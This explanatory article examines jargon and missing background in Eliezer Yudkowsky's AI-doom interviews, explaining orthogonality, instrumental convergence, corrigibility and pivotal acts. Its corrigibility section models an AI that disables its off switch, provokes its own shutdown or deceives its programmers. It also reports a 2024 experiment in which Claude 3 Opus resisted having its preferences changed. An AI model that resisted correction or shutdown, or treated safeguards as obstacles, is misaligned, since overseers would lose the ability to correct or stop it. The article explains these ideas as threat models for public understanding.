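# Jargon and missing background in AI doom interviews for general audiences

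## The interviews and the idea of inferential distance

AI doom proponents argue publicly that superhuman artificial intelligence will probably cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods. The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who has worked on the question for more than twenty years, mostly for specialist audiences. In 2023 he began giving long interviews on podcasts with large numbers of lay listeners who had not read the literature on AI risk. Many of them, including some sympathetic ones, complained that they got lost because he used insider terms and left background unstated.

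### Yudkowsky, LessWrong and the turn to outside audiences

Yudkowsky calls himself a decision theorist, someone who studies how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”*, a transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he tells the podcaster Sam Harris that he never went to high school or college and taught himself. He co-founded MIRI, then under another name, in 2000. Its first aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what people now call alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

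In the late 2000s he wrote roughly a blog post a day for two or three years, on probability, bias, evolution and minds. Readers call these essays the Sequences, and a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, collects them. He also founded LessWrong, the online forum where much of the doom argument and its vocabulary developed and where regulars often treat the Sequences as shared background. Someone listening to a podcast in the car can't click a link to look up a strange term, as a newcomer to the forum can.

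Until 2023 MIRI spoke mainly to people who might do technical work on the problem. In February of that year, three months after the release of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky explained on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless why he was now addressing a wider audience. He said he had time because he was burned out and on something of a sabbatical. He had also exhausted the avenues of research that had given him hope, and AI had become powerful enough that outsiders could now understand his worry. He described the appearance as an experiment and expected little good to come of it. The response surprised his colleagues, and during that year MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research.

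### The interviews

Harris, a neuroscientist who writes popular books, released Making Sense's *AI* (2018) on 6 February 2018, five years before the 2023 interviews. His audio edition lasts a little over two hours. Bankless released *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) on 20 February. Fridman's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky — Why AI will kill us* (2023) followed a week apart, and EconTalk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023) came out on 8 May. The four 2023 interviews total more than ten hours and came out within eleven weeks.

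| Date | Podcast and host | Length | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2018 | Making Sense, Sam Harris | 2 h 8 min | People interested in philosophy, religion and public debate |
| 20 February 2023 | Bankless, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman | over 1 h 44 min | Cryptocurrency investors |
| 30 March 2023 | Lex Fridman Podcast, Lex Fridman | 3 h 22 min | General, with a leaning towards science and technology |
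| 6 April 2023 | Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel | 4 h 3 min | People who follow technology and research |
| 8 May 2023 | EconTalk, Russ Roberts | 1 h 17 min | People interested in economics and ideas |

The Lex Fridman Podcast video had at least 1.8 million views on YouTube. Less of each interview went to the core argument than its running time suggests. The Bankless chapter on alignment starts almost 33 minutes in, and the Lex Fridman Podcast chapter on how AI might kill people starts after an hour and 35 minutes. Patel advises in his notes for the Dwarkesh Podcast that anyone who wants the crux should skip to two hours and 35 minutes.

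A second round of interviews accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky published in September 2025 with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. It became a New York Times bestseller, according to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026). Harris interviewed both men for *Can We Survive AI?* (2025) on 16 September. In October Yudkowsky went on Modern Wisdom, Chris Williamson's general-interest podcast, and on Ezra Klein's New York Times show, whose listeners mostly come for politics and policy.

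### The argument in seven steps

No single interview sets out the whole case in order, so the seven steps below draw on MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction for newcomers, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a plain account of the book.

1. AI will not stop at the human level. Companies are trying to build systems that can do anything a person can do, and nothing puts a ceiling there. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. The end point is superintelligence: AI better than any human, and than humanity together, at all or nearly all mental tasks.

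2. An AI that can finish long, difficult projects will behave as if it had goals. It will keep steering towards some outcome and find ways round obstacles, much as the chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win. This requires no feelings.

3. The makers cannot reliably choose those goals. Nobody writes a modern AI's behaviour by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the outputs score well, and what the system ends up pursuing may only overlap with what the trainers rewarded. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food. Their descendants like sweetness, and invented sucralose, which has no calories.

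4. A goal that misses the target will probably have no place for human welfare, and more intelligence will not correct it.

5. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and gains resources. People can switch machines off, and they use land, energy and matter that could serve the goal.

6. In a conflict, humanity would lose. An AI could copy itself, think faster than people and pay or trick some of them into acting for it. Nobody can list its moves in advance, but nobody can list Stockfish's moves either, and it is still safe to predict that Stockfish wins.

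7. There is no second attempt. Engineers normally learn by failing, but a method that works on weak systems may fail for the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone.

If all seven hold, building superintelligence with present methods kills everyone, no matter who builds it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon.

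Most of the specialist vocabulary relates to steps 4 and 5. The orthogonality thesis, which supports step 4, claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Step 5 is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same useful sub-goals. Because of step 5, proponents expect AI to lack corrigibility, the disposition to let its makers correct it or switch it off. A pivotal act is a single action with a powerful AI that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The term comes up in the search for solutions and is not part of the argument itself.

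Each step also depends on earlier ideas. At step 4, for example, a listener may grant that nobody knows what goals will emerge and conclude that a good outcome is about as likely as a bad one. MIRI's researchers call that inference a fallacy in the LessWrong version of *The problem* (2025), because most of the goals an AI could have, and most of the states of the world it could aim at, would be very bad for people. Anyone who has not met this point will find step 4 arbitrary. Step 2 can stop people too. In a quotation from the Modern Wisdom interview that foyle posted to LessWrong in *foyle's shortform*, Yudkowsky speaks of a "sticking point" for some people over whether an AI has preferences at all.

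The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini divide the material differently in a review for the journal *Philosophy Compass*. They separate an argument about power-seeking, which covers roughly steps 2 to 6, from an argument that human-level AI would lead to rapid further progress, which belongs with step 1. They also examine why anyone would build and deploy such systems despite the danger. The seven steps rest on the assumption that people would do so, but a sceptical newcomer may well ask about this first.

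### Inferential distance

LessWrong contributors define the inferential distance between two people, for a given piece of knowledge, as the number of steps or concepts they must share before one can explain it to the other. In an interview, it is the number of ideas a listener has to take in before a claim makes sense. The LessWrong example is explaining the evidence for evolution. A physicist who had never heard of evolution would already understand what evidence is and why simpler explanations are preferable, so the explanation could start at once. Someone with no background in science would need to learn those ideas first, and a short conversation would probably end before reaching the fossil evidence.

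The idea of inferential distance comes from Yudkowsky's October 2007 essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, part of the Sequences. The essay starts with human prehistory, when people lived in bands of at most 200, without writing, and everyone knew nearly everything that anyone else in the band knew. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis was or why water is good to drink. Explaining something meant supplying one missing fact or, at most, one new concept.

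On this account, people still expect every explanation to be that short. When a listener doesn't understand, the speaker goes back one step, but the listener needs two or more. The listener hears a confident claim without visible support. Yudkowsky writes that in a small band, a person who talked like that was "a liar or an idiot", since nobody had well-supported knowledge that the others had never heard of. So the listener takes the speaker for a fool or a crank, and the speaker, who thinks the point is obvious, thinks the same of the listener. Telling the listener that they lack the background does not help, because it sounds condescending.

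Suppose Yudkowsky claims, at step 6 of the seven, that an AI would wipe people out without warning. The host looks doubtful, so Yudkowsky goes back to step 5 and explains why an AI would want the resources. But the listener had already disagreed at step 3, where they assumed that engineers type in an AI's goals, so step 5 sounds to them like a second wild claim in support of the first.

The prehistoric part is a conjecture. Yudkowsky offers no evidence for it in the essay, and LessWrong contributors describe it only as an explanation that "some people have attempted". One reason to doubt it is that even a small band may have had healers or trackers whose skills the others did not share. Still, people may underestimate how much they have to explain whether or not their ancestors lived in bands of 200.

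There is evidence for that narrower claim in research on what psychologists call the "curse of knowledge". In *Automatic jargon identifier for scientists engaging with the public*, Rakedzon, Segev and colleagues (2017) write that people who know something may be unable to remember not knowing it. Elizabeth Newton ran the classic demonstration for a 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford University. Some participants tapped out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table, and others tried to name the songs. The tappers expected their listeners to get about half of them right, but the listeners named only 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. Tappers hear the melody in their heads while tapping and have trouble imagining how it sounds to someone who hears only the knocks.

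Newton's result supports half of Yudkowsky's account, that people who know something can badly overestimate how much of it they are getting across. It does not show that a confused listener goes on to judge the speaker a crank. Tapping songs is also very different from arguing about AI, partly because a tapper cannot add the missing melody, whereas a guest on a three-hour podcast can stop and explain.

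### How quickly a chain loses people

Suppose a listener has a 90% chance of following each of the seven steps, provided they followed the ones before. Their chance of following all seven is 0.9^7, or about 48%. At 80% per step, it falls to about 21%. If each step also depends on an unstated premise that the listener has to supply, there are fourteen things to get right, and even at 90% for each, only about 23% of listeners reach the end. For nine in ten listeners to follow all seven steps, each step must succeed about 98.5% of the time.

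The figures are an illustration, and real audiences don't lose people so evenly. If one listener in ten stops following at the first step and the other nine understand everything, 90% of the audience follows each step and 90% also follows the whole argument. The arithmetic also covers only whether people follow the argument. A listener can understand all seven steps and think step 4 is false, and an argument may be sound even if no one is still following it by step 3.

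### Unknown words and missing premises

A listener can fail to follow a step in an argument for two reasons, and people who complain about "jargon" tend to treat them as one. The first is that the listener doesn't know a word. When Yudkowsky told Harris that he worried about an AI with "a randomly rolled utility function", a lay listener could get stuck on "utility function", a term for a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. A short definition solves most of this problem.

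The other fault is a missing premise, which can occur even when every word is familiar. On Bankless, Adams asked why an AI would want to kill everyone. Yudkowsky answered that it would neither hate people nor love them, and that they are made of atoms it could use for something else. The words are simple, but the answer depends on steps 3, 4 and 5, and soon afterwards Adams asked why an AI could not be "nice", like a gentle parent. He needed a reason to expect that niceness would not arise by itself, which a glossary could not have given him. The main example in the 2007 essay has the same fault. A biologist defends evolution as "the simplest explanation" to someone who understands the phrase but has never learned why scientists give simplicity so much weight.

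Word counts can detect only the first fault. Rakedzon and colleagues built a program that marks a word as jargon if it appears fewer than 50 times in about 90 million words from BBC websites. They cite earlier research which found that readers need to know about 98% of the words in a text to understand it accurately. Yudkowsky's remark about atoms would presumably pass easily. "Alignment" is a harder case, because a listener may know the word from car wheels or party politics and not realize that it has a special meaning here.

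## What orthogonality, corrigibility and pivotal act mean, and what each assumes

Scott Alexander's blog post *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* defines corrigibility as "a tendency for AIs to let humans change their values". This one-line definition doesn't tell a lay listener why an AI would lack the tendency or why engineers couldn't simply add it. Yudkowsky's specialist writing takes that background for granted, and he says so in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 LessWrong essay listing his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the full range of human mental abilities) to kill everyone. He assumes readers know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are "and why they're true", and tells everyone else to find a different introduction.

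### Orthogonality

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, is the claim that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, almost every point on the graph stands for an AI that could exist, including a brilliant one whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

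In this definition, a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and "intelligence" covers only "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". In everyday speech the word often includes good sense too, so someone who devoted their life to counting sand would not strike most people as very bright. Bostrom leaves good sense out on purpose. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with a normal concern for his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning.

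Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Yudkowsky argues for the thesis at greater length in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. He reasons that if aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made, people could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. A machine could do the same planning with paperclips as its final goal and no payment. He calls the claim that such a machine is possible the weak form of the thesis. The strong form adds that the machine needs no special defect, such as a blind spot that stops it from noticing that people find paperclips pointless.

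Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point for general readers in *Orthogonality*, part of the online material for their 2025 book. A parent who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family doesn't stop because cubes are boring. A machine that takes whatever action leads to the most cubes wouldn't stop either. It could get top marks in an ethics exam and go on making cubes, since knowing which action is morally best doesn't affect what it does.

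We can't infer from orthogonality what goals a real AI would have. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence may be possible but not easy to build. On Arbital, Yudkowsky concludes that people can build a nice AI, but that they can also fail, and that an AI that turns out wrong will not decide to be nice by itself.

The case for doom therefore needs a further claim, that present training methods will probably produce goals with no place for human welfare. The evidence for that has to come from how training works, as in the comparison with evolution and sucralose at step 3 of the seven. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it can't come from the orthogonality thesis. Others have been less careful. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do good by evidence and calculation), accuses advocates of sliding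 between three claims: that a hostile superintelligence is possible, that there is a substantial chance of one, and that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated. It partly blames misleading language in the founding papers. There is some ground for this in Bostrom's conclusion, where, after arguing only for what is possible, he adds that an AI devoted to the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare.

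The usual lay reply is that a really smart AI would know better. People who say this think intelligence brings decent goals with it, however badly the engineers do their job, so they reject the claim that a clever mind can have any goal. Facts about training don't address this view, because if they are right, a machine with a bad goal would drop it as it became smarter.

The reply has a serious philosophical version. In *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a blogger who accepts moral realism, the view that some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone thinks, argues that a mind far above any human would discover those things and start to pursue them. The blogger puts the chance that the thesis is true at close to 50%. Bostrom answers that a machine might plan perfectly and still lack whatever faculty lets people grasp moral facts or feel moved by them. His answer depends partly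 on defining "intelligence" as planning alone, which makes cleverness without goodness easy to imagine. A moral realist can still ask whether minds that plan so well would in practice lack the moral faculty. Yudkowsky replies on Arbital that a paperclip-making machine would be just as powerful if people refused to call it intelligent.

A listener who says "but the companies will train it to be nice" has a different objection. They may well accept that a clever machine could want anything and doubt only that this one will want something bad, so explaining orthogonality again won't address their objection.

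### Instrumental convergence

An AI that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi might sit in a data centre and calculate them. Orthogonality alone gives people no reason to fear such an AI. The conflict comes from instrumental convergence, step 5 of the seven. Bostrom defines it in the same paper as the thesis that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because those goals would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He credits the underlying idea to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who published two papers on it in 2008.

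Bostrom lists greater intelligence and better technology, along with survival, an unchanged goal and resources, which are named in step 5. To illustrate why an agent would protect its goal, Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't now want anyone to die.

The AI that calculates pi would want resources because more computers would let it calculate more digits. The same can hold for goals that sound modest. An AI whose task is to make 32 paperclips could finish and then use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less and less certainty, but if nothing else matters to the AI and the checks have no downside, it has no reason to stop.

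Lay listeners can easily mistake this for a claim that machines have a survival instinct, and reply that instincts come from evolution, which AI never went through. Omohundro's phrase "basic drives" encourages this misreading. Bostrom objects to the phrase for that reason and points out that nobody has a "drive" to fill in a tax return. People file their returns to stay out of trouble, whatever their other goals. On his account, an AI would avoid shutdown for a similar practical reason, without any fear of death.

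The thesis has more limits than its short versions suggest. It assumes an AI that plans towards some future outcome and understands its own situation. An agent with weak technology may gain too little from extra resources to justify acquiring them, and one with equally powerful rivals may find no resources left to take. Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how such rivalry would affect the thesis. An agent might also change its own final goal to win the trust of others. Bostrom accepts that people might arrange matters so that an AI does best by helping them, but he worries that it would stop helping once the arrangement ended. An AI whose goal was to calculate digits of pi, for example, would turn on humans if it came to expect more digits from a world without them.

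### Corrigibility

If almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown and protect that goal, its makers will want an AI that accepts correction anyway. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues including Yudkowsky and the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, introduced the term for this. Robert Miles had suggested the word in an online discussion the year before. The paper calls an AI corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Because the definition depends on what the creators regard as corrective, the AI has to cooperate even when it thinks they are wrong.

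The paper sets at least four requirements. The AI must tolerate attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' control when it rewrites itself or builds other machines. LessWrong's entry on *Corrigibility* is less demanding. It treats rebuilding a broken switch as part of a stronger version, since people may not want an AI that is eager to help them shut it down. A plain way to say what the two definitions share is "it lets us fix it or switch it off, even when it disagrees".

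This sounds like a routine feature to someone who has only used ordinary machines, and for those machines it is. In 2015, Soares and colleagues agreed that programmers could stop and modify the AI systems of the time at will. They expected trouble once an AI became capable enough to think of disabling the switch or talking people out of using it. They studied that trouble through a simplified case, the shutdown problem, and did not plan to fit real AIs with such a button.

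Suppose an AI scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 if someone switches it off first, which has a 50% chance of happening. The AI can prevent this by disabling its off switch, but doing so lowers its score by 1. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If it disables the switch, it is sure to finish and scores 10 − 1 = 9. An AI that chooses the higher expected score will therefore disable the switch, even if it doesn't dislike being off, because it can't finish the task while off. Yudkowsky makes this point in *AGI Ruin* with the line "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead".

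The obvious fix is to reward the AI for shutting down. With a reward of 10, leaving the switch alone is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, and disabling it is still worth 9, so the AI leaves it alone. But if the reward is too high, the AI will do better if someone presses the button, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might do harm on purpose to frighten its programmers into pressing it. The table below assumes that provoking a shutdown always works and, like disabling the switch, subtracts 1 from the outcome's value.

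| Payment on shutdown | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Provoke a shutdown | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 | Disables the switch |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Leaves it alone |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 | Provokes a shutdown |

With these figures, any compensation between 8 and 12 keeps the AI from interfering, but only because the AI loses something by interfering. If it finds a way to interfere that loses it only 0.1, the compensation has to lie between 9.8 and 10.2. The smaller that loss, the closer the compensation must be to exactly 10.

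The right reward for shutting down also changes as the work goes on. If the task goes well and is now worth 30, a reward of 10 is far too low, because leaving the switch gives 20 and disabling it gives 29. If the task goes badly and is worth only 4, leaving the switch gives 7 and provoking a shutdown gives 9. Soares and colleagues handle this with a variation on Armstrong's method of utility indifference. Their version continually resets the reward to match what the AI expects to get if nobody presses the button. The AI then has nothing to gain by making a shutdown more or less likely at any given value of the task.

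It also has no reason to keep the switch working. Suppose the wire to the switch comes loose. If the AI ignores the wire, it finishes its task and gets 10. If it mends the wire, it gets 9.9, whether or not anyone later presses the button, so it ignores the wire. It would also remove the switch altogether if doing so gained it 0.1. Nor does it have any reason to make sure that the things it builds can be stopped. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site, and prove that it would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command.

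Penalizing the AI for machinery that keeps running after a shutdown doesn't help. If the penalty is 1,000 points, the method raises the AI's compensation for shutdown by 1,000 points, because it is designed to make shutdown and normal operation equally good. The method therefore makes the AI indifferent both to the button and to whatever happens after someone presses it. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, according to Soares and colleagues, but it leads the AI to act as if it had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

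Their variation has a stranger defect when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 on average if it just watches. But it can build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so "what the AI expects to get if nobody presses the button" becomes 10. The reward for shutdown rises to match, and the AI now gets 10 however the coin lands. In a more realistic setting, an AI like this might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed.

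Soares and colleagues found no formula that met all their requirements. They also argue against simply forbidding bad behaviour. An AI penalised for deception still gains from misleading people, so it has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to fight the heating coil.

Ten years later the problem was still open. Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* that MIRI held workshops on it with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and that nobody had a really good idea. They add that the world has put far less effort into it than into string theory. They now regret presenting the problem as one about shutdown. They wanted an AI that would accept corrections to its preferences in general, but the button,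 which they chose as a concrete example, led people to miss this. More recently, Max Harms, a MIRI researcher whom Robert Wiblin interviewed in October 2025, suggests making corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the AI's only goal instead of trying to combine it with a useful goal. He regards the plan as very risky.

The calculation assumes that an advanced AI will act like something that adds up scores and picks the highest, which a lay listener may reasonably doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody gives today's AIs a list of scores. They compare their model to a physics exercise with a perfectly smooth slope, since someone who can't solve the easy version won't manage the real one. They also make an argument that doesn't need exact scores, reprinted in the 2025 LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. They argue that training an AI to solve hard problems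 means training it to find ways round obstacles, and that its makers' safeguards are obstacles, so the same habits of thought that make it useful would lead it past them.

In 2025, sceptics responded by pointing to existing AI systems. In a comment on the same LessWrong post, one reader said that Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have all the self-knowledge that Yudkowsky had earlier said should make an AI resist shutdown, and asked whether anyone expected it to hack into the company to save itself. A comment on *Why corrigibility matters if it matters at all* went further and called the problem solved, on the grounds that when Grok, Elon Musk's AI, began promoting Nazism in July 2025, its makers corrected it within a week.

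The Grok example uses "correct" in its everyday sense. The company could change Grok whether or not it cooperated, because the company controlled the computers. The point about Sonnet is better, because it tests a prediction about when resistance should start. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2024 experiment in which an older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, resisted having its preferences changed. Neither case settles how a much more capable system would behave.

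That kind of experiment can confuse a newcomer in another way. Alexander quotes a critic who called the whole worry "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose" because people call an AI dangerous if it resists attempts to make it evil, and also if it doesn't, since then anyone can corrupt it. The complaint makes sense if you assume the AI's present values are good. People who care about corrigibility expect the first attempt at an AI's values to be wrong, perhaps in ways nobody has noticed, and they want to be able to try again.

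### Pivotal act

The LessWrong post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes Yudkowsky's formal definition of a pivotal act as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is surprisingly broad and doesn't mention AI, but it sets a very high bar. Yudkowsky labels the term "guarded", meaning that people should resist stretching it. A machine that proved mathematical theorems on request would be useful to safety researchers, but using it would not count as a pivotal act because the danger would remain. Using a machine that copied fifty human researchers into computers and ran them at 10,000 times normal speed would count, because they could do centuries of work on alignment in a short time.

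*AGI Ruin* uses "pivotal act" in the narrower sense of one big action that stops everyone else from building a deadly AI. To understand why anyone would want this, a listener needs to know the strategic situation Yudkowsky describes just before he introduces the term.

He starts from the claim that humanity can't just decide against building AGI. GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods. He estimates that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If the large companies all held back, that would only delay AGI, unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely worldwide.

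Building only weak, safe systems doesn't solve this either. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. So the first developer to have a powerful AI under control must use it to stop the others from finishing theirs, while there are still few of them. He thinks nothing weak enough to be inherently safe could do this, because if it could, people would already be able to do it without AI.

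His example is "burn all GPUs", with tiny machines that would hunt down the chips around the world. He says he doesn't advocate doing this, because the machines would have to work in a very complicated environment, which would make the AI needlessly difficult to align. He uses the example as a rough estimate, and calls it a mild overestimate, of how much power a pivotal act takes. He can then test other people's proposals by asking whether they could control an AI strong enough to burn all the GPUs. He expects every real candidate to be politically unacceptable, so he chose an example he could disown when somebody took offence.

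A speaker who uses "burn all GPUs" as an example because he can disown it is relying on people to hear the disclaimer. Without it, a lay listener will naturally take the example for the plan. Insiders have had trouble with the term "pivotal act" too. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* suggests that most people picked it up from context and never read the definition, which had also changed. Until late 2021, Yudkowsky used "pivotal" for catastrophes as well as rescues, so an AI wiping out humanity would have counted.

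The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to the idea itself. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), which mentions neither Yudkowsky nor *AGI Ruin*, he argues against reasoning he had heard from dozens of people. They said that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build it safely let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch writes that some of these people were joking but at least a dozen were serious.

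Critch accepts both premises, except that he would say "the world", not the first group, lets the other projects continue. This is why he disagrees with the conclusion. He thinks the first group doesn't have to act alone. Well before it has AGI, it will probably have developed other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

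He also argues that the intention does harm even if nobody ever acts on it. A company that plans to attack its rivals will struggle to work with anyone else, and its own staff will begin to distrust each other. If the company does get a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use the AI before someone can intervene. Staff who leave will tell others about the plan, and the other companies, afraid for their property and even their safety, will take more risks and speed up the race the plan was supposed to end.

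Critch thinks humanity should have tools for shutting down a runaway AI in an emergency, including some that destroy hardware, but that AI companies should not be the ones to plan them. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that many people and institutions could bring about the change of course through separate acts.

Critch and Yudkowsky differ mainly over whether outsiders would act in time. In 2022 Yudkowsky had little hope that they would, noting that the leaders of some large AI laboratories openly scorned talk of AGI safety. If he is right, showing them a dangerous ability might only make them want it. But this doesn't answer Critch's point about intentions, because even the only plan that would work could make the race more dangerous from the day people learn of it. Critch's criticism also doesn't cover every act that fits the formal definition. Copying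 researchers into computers, for example, would not require an attack on anyone. A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* would drop the term because it pushes people to look for heroic actions, when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways.

### The terms in plain words

| Term | Plain phrase | Premises it assumes | What the plain phrase loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality thesis | A very clever machine could want almost anything | "Intelligence" means skill at planning; understanding morality does not by itself make an agent act on it | The limit to what is possible: a listener may hear a prediction that the machine will want something bad |
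| Instrumental convergence | Whatever it wants, staying on and getting more resources will help | The AI plans ahead and understands its situation; taking what it needs is cheaper than cooperating | The exceptions, such as agents with weak technology or strong rivals |
| Corrigibility | It lets us fix it or switch it off, even when it disagrees | Its first goals will contain mistakes; it could interfere with the switch; nearly any goal gives it a reason to | The duties beyond obedience: not deceiving anyone, keeping the switch working, and building the same control into other machines |
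| Pivotal act | One big move that stops everyone else from building a deadly AI | Many groups will soon be able to build one; agreements will not hold them all back; a weak AI cannot do the job | The broader formal definition, which includes rescues that stop nobody by force |

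## The complaint that insider language lost lay listeners

Most people who complained about Yudkowsky's interviews wrote that he talked as if his listeners already knew the argument. They seldom objected to a particular word such as "corrigibility". Many shared his fears and thought he was wasting a rare chance to reach outsiders. The strongest form of the complaint is that a confusing interview is worse than no interview. One LessWrong member, writing in October 2025, expected unconvinced listeners to come away thinking the case was "muddled and confusing and not really worth listening to".

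### The Fridman interview

After the Fridman interview of March 2023, a LessWrong member predicted that it would bring more newcomers to the forum than Bankless had. Another member liked the interview but thought it hadn't properly explained instrumental convergence, which they considered essential for a new audience. The member wrote that listeners who haven't heard why harmless-sounding goals lead to conflict with people tend to assume that "some leap is required" before that conflict arises. They picture a machine that has to turn hostile, which sounds like something engineers could prevent.

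One person agreed in a reply that Yudkowsky's delivery suffered in many places from "assuming that listeners have a lot of prior knowledge/context". They thought this was one of the most important things left for him to improve, and that he already conveyed emotion very well. Others complained separately that a thought experiment had stalled, and some of them blamed Fridman for changing the subject.

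Two people in the discussion said they were new, and their questions show what the interview had left out. One was a regular listener to Fridman's podcast who had read little of Yudkowsky's work. Yudkowsky had compared an AI to a fast-thinking human whom much slower aliens keep in a box. The listener found this a good way to imagine a large gap in intelligence, but thought it assumed that an AI would be alien to us. Since AI learns from human writing, they preferred to imagine the mathematician John von Neumann in a box in a world of slower humans. Von Neumann would not try to kill everyone, they reasoned, even if he disagreed with how people ran the world.

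This listener was missing step 3 of the seven, the claim that training doesn't reliably produce the goals its designers want. An AI that learns to predict human writing is rewarded for correct predictions, which it can make without wanting what people want. Yudkowsky had said in the interview that such an AI need not be human inside, but the listener hadn't heard a reason to believe it.

They also argued against it, saying that different mathematical methods for finding the highest point of a curve tend to find the same point, so evolution and AI training might arrive at similar minds. A reply explained that these methods find a high point near where they start, and a curve can have many peaks of about the same height. Two systems could therefore predict text equally well and still be very different inside. Another reply linked to an essay Yudkowsky had written fifteen years earlier about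 the range of possible minds, and added that an AI made by humans would not be a random pick from that range. So the missing background was available, but on a forum that most of Fridman's audience had never visited.

The other newcomer asked why the mind in the box would care how slowly people move, since software doesn't grow old. Step 5 explains why the AI would have a reason to hurry even if it didn't feel impatient. While it waits, people might switch it off, change its goal or build a rival.

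Other commenters, who didn't say whether they were new, asked about different steps. One doubted step 1 because they couldn't see how a system trained only to imitate people could come up with anything new. In reply, someone recalled an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He argued that a system that predicted the words of the best expert in every field would have all their abilities and could combine them to go further than any of those experts.

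Another commenter doubted Yudkowsky's claim that weak AI couldn't help with alignment because it would learn to give answers that people approve of, whether or not they were true. The commenter pointed out that if you ask for the cube root of 148,877, you'll approve only 53, because you can check it. And if the Wright brothers had received half an explanation of how wings work, their experiments would have shown them that something was missing. This objection overlooks step 7. The Wright brothers could try again after a wing failed, but on Yudkowsky's account a failed test of a superintelligence kills everyone. A plan for aligning one is also harder to check than a cube root.

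One person in the discussion objected to step 7 because they thought Yudkowsky was contradicting himself. He believed both that checking a solution is easier than finding one and that people couldn't check an AI's solution. Someone suggested in reply that the difference was deception, because human researchers who check each other's work don't usually have to worry that a colleague is trying to fool them.

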